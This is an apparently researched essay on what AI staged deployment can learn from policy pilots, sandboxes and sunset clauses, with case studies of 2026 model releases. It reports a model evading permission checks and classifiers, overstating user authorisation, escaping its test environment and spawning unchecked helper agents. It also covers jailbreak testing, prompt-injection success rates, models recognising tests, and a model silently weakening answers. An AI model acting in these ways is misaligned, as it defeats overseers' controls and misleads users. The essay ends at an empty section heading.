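# What AI deployment oversight can borrow from how public policy is piloted and evaluated

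## Unintended consequences and the tools governments use to find them

An unintended consequence is any effect, harmful or not, that the makers of a law or system did not aim for. For example, people can rearrange their affairs around a new tax, or a subsidy can attract applicants nobody had in mind. Governments have several tools for finding such effects, some of which work before a policy reaches everyone and some only afterwards. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release powerful systems in stages for a similar purpose, and since 2026 the US government has done so too. How much developers can borrow from public policy depends on why unintended consequences arise and what each government tool does about them.

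### Merton's five reasons

Most later writers start from *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton asked why deliberate action so regularly has results that the actor did not foresee, and warned against assuming that such results are bad. "Unanticipated" is slightly narrower than "unintended". A ministry that builds a road knowing it will bring noise has anticipated the noise without intending it.

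Ignorance is the first cause on Merton's list. Finding things out takes time and money, so people who have to act today often act sensibly on incomplete knowledge. Error includes misreading a situation, reasoning badly from it and carrying out the plan badly. Merton singled out the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again after circumstances have changed. In what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", the actor wants the immediate result so badly that they ignore later ones, even if they could easily find out about them. Basic values can have the same effect when someone acts out of duty without considering what follows. Merton's example, from Max Weber, was Protestant asceticism, which encouraged hard work and discouraged spending, and so built up the wealth that eventually eroded the asceticism.

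The last reason is the self-defeating prediction, where people respond to a public forecast in ways that can make it wrong. Merton pointed out that astronomers don't have this problem, because forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Marx, however, predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow steadily poorer, and the socialists who spread this prediction also encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process.

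These reasons do not all call for the same remedy. A trial can reduce ignorance and expose some errors. It does much less about interest and values, because an official who does not want to know about later effects can ignore a trial as easily as a warning. In that case, either someone else must have a duty to look for those effects, or the policy must lapse unless someone defends it. Self-defeating prediction is a problem for trials themselves, since people who know they are in one may behave differently. A similar problem now arises in testing AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

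Merton also named two difficulties in studying unintended consequences after the fact. The first is working out how much of what followed the action caused. The second is that people revise their purposes in hindsight, so they come to see a surprising result as what they wanted all along. A good trial has to deal with both difficulties in advance.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Merton explained why people fail to foresee effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can still control a technology while it is young, but nobody knows enough about its harms then to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

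The car, one of the technologies whose history Collingridge reviewed, is an example. In July 1906 Colonel Warde, an MP, asked the government about the danger to health and damage to property from dust raised by motor traffic. The minister, John Burns, replied that he had passed such complaints to the Royal Commission on Motor Cars, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 04 July 1906 vol 160 c21* (1906). A century later *Locked into the car* (2018), from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), listed the problems of congestion, accidents, sedentary lifestyles and the land taken up by vehicle infrastructure. Accidents were already known in 1906, but sedentary lifestyles would have been hard to attribute to the car. By the time that effect was clear, roads, car parks and repair facilities had locked the technology in.

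Collingridge's response to the difficulty of controlling technology, as Genus and Stirling describe it, was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody can know that cost beforehand, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. He also wanted to keep several technical options open and to continue monitoring for as long as debate is possible. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, because these make mistakes slow and expensive to correct. Genus and Stirling point out that although Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, he never explained how to identify them in advance.

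Regulators have managed some new technologies better than the bleakest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, distinguishes two conditions for managing a risk, knowledge of the risk and the capacity to control it, and examines cases where regulators did well. In one group, the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, so regulators understood it early enough. In another group, which includes civil aviation and nuclear power, the worst failures are rare and hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run the systems, with layers of redundant safety built in. Regulators have struggled more where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability.

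General-purpose AI seems to fit both of those harder descriptions. But as in aviation, a small number of technically able companies build the most capable systems. The capacity to control AI may therefore be stronger than the knowledge of what needs controlling, at least while those companies keep the systems on their own computers.

Bengio and colleagues describe a recent problem similar to Collingridge's, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Waiting for that evidence leaves society exposed, while acting too early can entrench a rule that does not work. The risk of acting early is more serious here than in the short version of Collingridge's problem, where regulators only lack knowledge of a technology's effects. An early rule can also have unintended consequences of its own.

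*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names two ways to deal with this problem: keeping regulation flexible enough to adapt and predicting possible futures as early as one can. A third is a small-scale trial, which provides some real evidence while changes are still easy to make.

### Four policy tools

A pilot is a limited trial of a policy or system that its makers run to decide whether and how to extend it. Two of the four tools are trials of this kind, run before general adoption. A sunset clause takes effect on a fixed end date, and a post-implementation review takes place after adoption. Tools used later can draw on more evidence, but by then more practices and arrangements have developed around the policy.

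In a **regulatory sandbox**, a regulator supervises a firm's trial of a new product for a limited time, often waiving or relaxing some rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first one for financial technology, in 2015 according to OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and in 2016 according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). Testing usually lasts no more than six months. OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes a Singapore pilot in which 16 specialist testers worked with 17 organisations that had deployed AI. One chatbot handled questions safely in English but leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. The OECD counts this pilot as a sandbox, although it describes expert testing more than a waiver of rules.

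A **randomized pilot** uses chance to decide which people or places get a policy first, so that those without it, called the control group, serve as a fair comparison. In 1998 the Mexican government began paying Progresa, a cash grant to poor families who kept their children in school and took them to clinics, in 320 villages randomly chosen from a group of 506. The other 186 waited until about the end of 1999, so researchers could compare the two sets of villages in the meantime.

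A **sunset clause** ends a law or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. UK Parliament's *Sunset clause* explains that legislators include one when they feel Parliament should have the chance to judge a law's merits again after a fixed period. The *Coronavirus Act 2020* gave British authorities emergency powers in the pandemic, and section 89 made the Act expire after two years, with a list of exceptions. UK Government's *Coronavirus Act analysis* presents the two-year limit as a balance between swift action and accountability. Ministers could extend provisions, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones.

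A **post-implementation review** is a formal check of what a rule has done and whether to keep it, carried out after the rule has been in force for some time. British ministers can write regulations that require such a review. According to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), the requirement may oblige the reviewer to consider whether the objectives remain appropriate and whether some other means could achieve them. Australia, for example, required plain packaging for cigarettes from December 2012, and its health department published a review in February 2016 that tried to separate the effect of the packaging from that of tobacco taxes.

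Review duties and sunset clauses both prompt policymakers to reconsider a law. If nobody acts, the law expires only if it has a sunset clause.

### Passing a law and releasing a model

An autonomous AI system, or AI agent, takes actions over several steps without a person approving each one. An agent might search the web, write and run a program, and email the result to a customer before anyone has looked at it. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier than other AI systems because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. The most capable agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

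Staged deployment means releasing an AI system to increasingly large groups, or with increasing freedom to act, and deciding after each stage whether to expand further. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes how this can work in medicine. The system first runs alongside normal care without influencing it, in what is called a silent shadow trial, and then goes through clinical pilots or staged rollouts before broad deployment.

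Releasing a widely used model resembles passing a law because both affect many people at once, and the effects depend on how those people respond. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026. Just as taxpayers look for gaps in the tax code, users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Lawmakers and developers therefore can't determine the effects just from the rules they wrote. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) concludes that AI policies should be provisional interventions, with revision and rollback planned from the outset. "Rollback" is a software term for replacing a released version of a system with an earlier one, so governments are already borrowing some ideas from engineers.

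The differences are at least as important, beginning with who decides. A legislature passes laws in public, but a private developer can release a model while keeping much of what it knows about the model to itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the main proposals for graduated release, including "structured access", in which users can reach a model only through an interface that lets the developer monitor them and revoke their access. It notes that all of these are decisions a developer makes about its own interface. A developer running its own trial therefore acts as both firm and regulator, and Merton's immediacy of interest applies with some force to a company with competitors.

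AI also differs in how quickly it changes. Australia's review of cigarette packaging came just over three years after the rule. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems went from failing professional licensing exams in law and medicine to passing them in the three years after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Legal scholars call the failure of legal institutions to keep up with technology the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as compounding the Collingridge dilemma. An AI review on the Australian timetable would describe a model that most users had already stopped using.

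Every copy of a model has the same flaws, whereas thousands of officials each apply a law a little differently, so a bad idea at one office may stay there. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots, contrasts the local, fixed systems of earlier automation with reusable models that can spread across sectors faster, while the maker keeps control and the impact falls downstream. Having identical copies can also help, because a fault a tester finds in one copy is present in all of them, and if the model runs on the developer's own computers, a single correction reaches everyone.

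A law that Parliament reviews after two years is still the law it passed, apart from any amendments, but developers often change AI models and the instructions and software tools around them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, recommends that the record of each run identify the exact version of the model, prompt, tools and policy. Without such a record, nobody can be sure that results from an earlier trial are relevant to the current system.

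### Five tasks for any mechanism

A sandbox and a software rollout seem to have little in common, but they can be compared on five tasks that follow fairly directly from the problems Merton and Collingridge described. Few mechanisms perform all five, and a mechanism that performs one very well may not perform another at all.

Exposure is the number of people, uses or miles over which a system could have caused harm. A trial can limit it by admitting few people, ending soon, or restricting what the system may do. For AI agents, the number of users can greatly understate exposure, because one user may set off thousands of actions in a day.

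**An evaluation should compare results with what would have happened anyway.** This comparison addresses Merton's causal difficulty. Suppose complaints to a bank fall by 10% in the year after it gives its customers an AI agent. If complaints fell by 8% over the same year at similar banks without one, the agent's contribution is closer to 2 percentage points than to 10. The bank could not learn this from its own before-and-after figures, however carefully it collected them.

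**Detecting harm** requires someone to notice the effect, including effects nobody listed in advance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* proposes automatic alerts for leaked data and for unusual patterns in an agent's use of its tools. These alerts catch the kinds of problems engineers thought to measure, but the Mandarin leak in Singapore came to light only because somebody tried Mandarin. The gap in Collingridge also matters here, because the people a system harms may not be its users and may have nobody to complain to.

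**Deciding whether to continue.** Evidence from a pilot has no effect until someone acts on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, raises two questions about any pilot: what observable condition leads to full deployment, and what condition ends the pilot? Without such conditions, a pilot can continue indefinitely as a recurring cost. Writing them down beforehand also addresses Merton's other difficulty, because it makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was what everyone had wanted.

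The difficulty of undoing a deployment is Collingridge's control cost. A developer can quickly restore an earlier version of a model that it runs on its own computers. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the developer cannot withdraw the copies that other people already hold. Even a perfect rollback restores only the system, so any confidential information that a chatbot has already given away remains exposed.

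## How AI models are released in stages

In February 2019, three years before ChatGPT, OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. The company first published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to write fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Between the first and last releases, outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. But two graduate students had trained and posted a model of about the same size in August, so the staged release allowed some months of study but gave OpenAI very little control over who could use such a model.

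Each stage of GPT-2's release was also irreversible, because OpenAI published the models' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their strongest models on their own computers. Between stages, they mostly change who may use a model and which requests its safeguards block.

### From the developer's staff to the public

In a full staged deployment, the developer gives the model first to its own staff, then to outside testers, selected partners, a small share of ordinary users, and finally everyone. Developers sometimes skip a stage or run two at once.

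A company's own staff use a new model first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September, describes how it tested several snapshots, or copies of the model saved at different points in training, and ran automatic monitors over the work that employees gave it. The monitors caught the model getting around broken permission checks and around classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for danger, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. A tester with a checklist might well have missed them, because they arose from ordinary work on real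 systems.

At this step the developer makes all the decisions, including whether to retrain the model, restrict it, stop or carry on. Anthropic, for instance, found that some training exercises had accidentally rewarded guessing at login credentials, and it removed those exercises from later training runs.

Outside testers try to make the model fail, or measure how much it could help someone who wants to do harm. Much of this work involves searching for jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding faults, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. Anthropic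 still launched the model, arguing that nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

The company therefore decides whether to release a model, with advice from outside testers. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself, and describes the outside testers' input as contributing to its launch decisions. One partner noticed that Fable 5.1 was reading files outside the closed-off environment meant to contain it, which Anthropic's own tests had missed. The partner then discovered that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. Partners made two further observations that Anthropic considered less worrying but could not describe without their permission, so people outside the company have to take its word for how minor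 they were.

Selected partners use the model for their own work, so the developer can see whether the safeguards get in the way. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a limited preview, begun in June, that was meant to test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still complete normal work reliably. The developer normally picks these partners and decides when to move to the next stage, but in 2026 the US government began to take part in both decisions.

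After general access, the developer monitors how often the safeguards trigger, looks for patterns of misuse across accounts and collects reports of new jailbreaks. It can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users also notice things that testers weren't asked about. Fable 5 at first gave weaker answers to some requests about AI research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic had tested the safeguards against thousands of hours of attacks, but this apparently hadn't prepared it for how honest customers would react to them. It quickly changed the rule, and the model now refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model, and tells the user either way.

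### Shadow running and canary release

Two techniques from ordinary software engineering can fill the gap between a few partners and everyone.

In shadow running, the software counterpart of medicine's silent shadow trials, the old version keeps serving users while the new version receives a copy of each request. Engineers record the new version's answers, compare them with the old version's, and investigate the differences. This tests the new version on the full variety of real requests, with hardly any risk of harm because no user sees its output.

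Shadow running suits an agent less well than a system that gives single answers. Suppose a shop tests a new agent for handling refunds this way. The old agent asks a customer for a receipt, whereas the new agent would have paid at once. The customer's next message answers the old agent's question, so nobody learns what would have happened after the payment. At each step, engineers can give the new agent the old agent's conversation so far and compare only its next move, but this tests single decisions, not a whole course of action. They can instead build simulated customers and bank accounts for the new agent to act on, but then they lose the real conditions that made shadow running attractive.

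In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of live traffic. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. A service might send 1% of its conversations to the new version and watch errors, response times, costs and complaints for a day or two. If any of these exceeds a limit the engineers set beforehand, software can send all the traffic back to the old version before a person has looked. Otherwise the share rises to perhaps 5%, then 25%, and eventually 100%.

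On a service with ten million conversations a day, a 1% canary release still exposes 100,000 of them to the new version. The limits set for the canary also cover only problems that engineers thought to measure and that appear quickly. For example, OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in a small test with users, but the company had to withdraw it within days of its general release.

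Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 launch mentions no canary release. The company made the model available everywhere on 9 June and three days later described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It did stage access for subscribers, but because computing capacity was limited. Subscribers would get Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, then pay for it separately until Anthropic had enough capacity to put it back in their plans. These dates did not depend on the model's safety, although such a schedule can look cautious from the outside.

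### Project Glasswing

The large expansion to general access in June followed two months of access for selected partners. In early April 2026 Anthropic had finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to offer it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

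Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

Mexico's government piloted Progresa in some villages to learn what the grant would do in others. Anthropic also learned from its Glasswing partners, but the main purpose of that stage was to give defenders time to repair software before attackers had a similar tool. Whether it achieved that purpose depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws have been repaired, which the number found doesn't show.

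Anthropic had also said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. Stating a condition for ending the restriction is better than running a pilot without one, but Anthropic both set the condition and judged when it had met it.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an order that gave the federal government a role in this sequence. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model and work with it to choose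 trusted partners for early access. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), also lawyers, give the framework's deadline as 1 August 2026.

Under the executive order's terms, the 30-day vetting period comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* gives the same reading. The government would therefore have the model before anyone in a programme like Glasswing, and the public would get it after both. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) instead describes vetting for up to a month before public release.

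Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that he postponed it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The version he signed specifies that it does not authorise compulsory licences or permits. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) nevertheless suggested that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and advised developers to consider whether their release dates should allow for the 30 days.

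### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, a week after the order. Fable 5 is for the public and routes most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling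 the model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

The cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

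This is the right comparison, because nobody can judge a jailbreak from its output alone. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a lot of money at stake. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, also examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The models returned in stages too. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) noted that the Commerce Department's letter that day did not mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5 thus came back before Fable 5, though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the authorities trusted a short list of users more than the classifiers. The controls ended on 30 June and general access resumed the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary,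 said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer would struggle to turn that into a test its own model could pass.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, which affects programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

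There was no agreed condition for stopping a release in that episode. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A shared scale would at least let a government explain why it stopped one model and not another.

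### GPT-5.6 and the federal framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group of partners. OpenAI said that the government had requested this arrangement and that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20, according to The Stack. Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that general release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

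Within six weeks of an order that ruled out compulsory licences, one company had withdrawn its model, Fable 5, under a legal directive, and OpenAI had waited 13 days for permission it did not formally need. OpenAI presented its cooperation as the quickest route to a broad release. After what had happened to Fable 5, releasing without permission would also have been risky.

The order's framework cannot become compulsory without a new legal basis. On 30 June Anthropic promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release. Other developers have no duty to do the same. Export controls let the government act fast, but they set no public standard of evidence. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set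 by statute, and in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing legislation to allow this.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos in its later releases. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, have identical parameters. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to people and organisations that the company has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the same arrangement, with organisations applying for Mythos through verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity.

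Here two groups use the same model on different terms, with no date for those terms to converge. This is more like licensing dangerous chemicals than running a pilot. The word "stage" is therefore slightly misleading, because in a staged deployment the restricted group gradually grows until it includes everyone.

The arrangement was meant to stop users from causing harm, but it also made them more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent reads. Anthropic measured this effect in a test of coding agents, giving an automated attacker 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its tries against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.68% against Claude Opus 5, a model with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Fable's rate was higher because its classifiers flagged most of the coding work as possible hacking and sent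 95% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An additional screen against injected instructions lowered the success rate to 2.05%.

Anthropic could see this only because it tested the whole system that customers get, including its classifiers and fallback model, rather than Mythos 5.1 alone.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

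A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer names the capabilities it considers most dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and explains what it will do when a model crosses one. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. For its threshold on AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it can attribute to AI. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs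 and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually releases it with stronger safeguards rather than withholding it. Anthropic, for example, treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower weapons threshold, and releases it with classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the weights.

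The measurements used to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold are inexact. On two long virology tasks Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. In another test it had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order, and it met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 viruses. Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. Of the chemistry experts who tried the model, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the lower threshold, so it assumes the model has. That seems sensible, but it works only where the safeguards are not too burdensome to apply to a model that may not need them.

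The frameworks began as public promises that companies could rewrite. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers still choose their own thresholds, and they may change the framework if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

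OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened important promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safety measures could not keep up, regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

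This argument has some merit, and some revision is healthy. Collingridge would not have wanted a company to stay bound to a test it no longer believes in. But a company revises its framework under competitive pressure, and readers cannot easily tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", after it had disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests. To its credit, Anthropic published the change, and it went ahead with the release.

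### A wait before a model helps build the next

Almost all the stages so far govern how a model reaches people outside the company. By then, the developer's own staff are already using it, including to build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would cover this internal use. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

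The case for a wait at this stage rests on speed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that models could hardly program four years earlier but now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. If a model with an unnoticed fault writes the training code or the tests for the next model, the fault may spread to a system that is harder to examine. Two or three months of supervised use might reveal the fault first. The rare workarounds that Anthropic's monitors caught in Mythos 5.1 are the kind of evidence that such a period could produce. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance because internal use leaves no public trace, which is presumably one reason for putting evaluators inside the companies.

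Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026, meaning that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Parts of the plan invite this suspicion. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for large and small companies, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. The wait is harder to explain as capture, because it would fall on whichever company has just built a much stronger model, holding back the leaders while their followers caught up. Much would depend on the wording, especially on whether "much stronger" means stronger than anyone's existing model or only stronger than the company's own last one. On the second reading, a small company catching up to the frontier would also have to wait.

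### What developers try to learn

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 before release covered seven areas: the catastrophic risks listed in its scaling policy, cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment, the model's welfare, and general capabilities. The federal order concentrates on cyberattacks. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 focused on misuse and whether the safeguards obstructed normal work. Developers can use most of this evidence to judge what a model can do and how easily someone could use it to cause harm.

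Hardly any of the testing concerns what happens to people once millions of them use the model. Anthropic does test how Mythos 5.1 responds in conversations about suicide and eating disorders, and whether it treats political views even-handedly. But these tests examine the model's answers, without tracking whether users get better or worse or change how they vote. The testing also doesn't track effects on jobs, on what students learn, or on people who never use the model but deal with someone who does.

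None of the decisions to widen, halt or resume access in the 2026 releases seems to have depended on an effect such as a change in employment, and most of the stages were too short to show one. GPT-5.6, for example, spent 13 days in preview. This is understandable, because a team can test a model's knowledge of virology in a few weeks without releasing it, whereas measuring an effect on employment takes real users, a long period and something to compare them with. A developer that waited for such evidence would fall behind its competitors, and its customers would go without any benefits of the model.

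Even the records that developers keep for safety are poorly suited to studying slower effects. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that all traffic be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread across many requests. To protect customers' privacy, it promised to use the data only for safety and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases.

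## Regulatory sandboxes: supervised trials under relaxed rules

When an AI developer previews a model, its partners report to the developer, which has a product to launch. In a regulatory sandbox, the firm also answers to a regulator, who can watch real customers use the product and stop the trial. But most research on sandboxes has measured how the firms fare afterwards, and much less is about their customers.

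### The FCA's sandbox, from entry to exit

Other countries quickly copied the sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

A firm can apply to the FCA's sandbox at any time of year. It has to meet five criteria: being in scope, genuine innovation, consumer benefit, readiness and need for support. To show need, a firm might argue that its product doesn't fit the existing rules, or that full authorisation would cost too much for a short test. According to the FCA's *Sandbox eligibility criteria*, the firm should also have done some testing and have a plan with clear objectives, parameters and success criteria. A product that looks designed to get around regulation counts against the applicant.

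The firm proposes the success criteria itself, though, and a definition of success is not the same as a condition for stopping.

The FCA's sandbox is stricter than the phrase "relaxed rules" suggests. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page, a firm carrying out a regulated activity still needs authorisation, which is restricted to the agreed test. The FCA can explain how it would interpret a rule in that test, or waive one of its own rules if the rule is too burdensome, but it can't waive national or international law. If neither guidance nor a waiver is possible, it can write a letter promising not to take enforcement action. The letter lasts only as long as the test and binds only the FCA, so customers keep any claims they have against the firm.

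Tests are normally short and involve a limited number of consumers, and each firm has a case manager at the FCA. The regulator can add safeguards to suit the product. In its 2017 review of the sandbox, the FCA described how firms testing automated financial advice had qualified human advisers check the software's recommendations.

Under the design that the FCA published in 2015, the firm reports during the test as agreed and writes a final report at the end. After the FCA reviews the report, the firm decides whether to offer the product more widely, which it can do only if the FCA lifts the restrictions on its authorisation. Every firm must also have an exit plan so that it can end the test at any point with as little harm as possible to participating customers.

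About 90% of the firms in the first cohort that finished testing went on towards a wider launch. This may be because the entry criteria had already kept out the bad products, or because the tests were too lenient to stop many.

### What the sandbox did for firms

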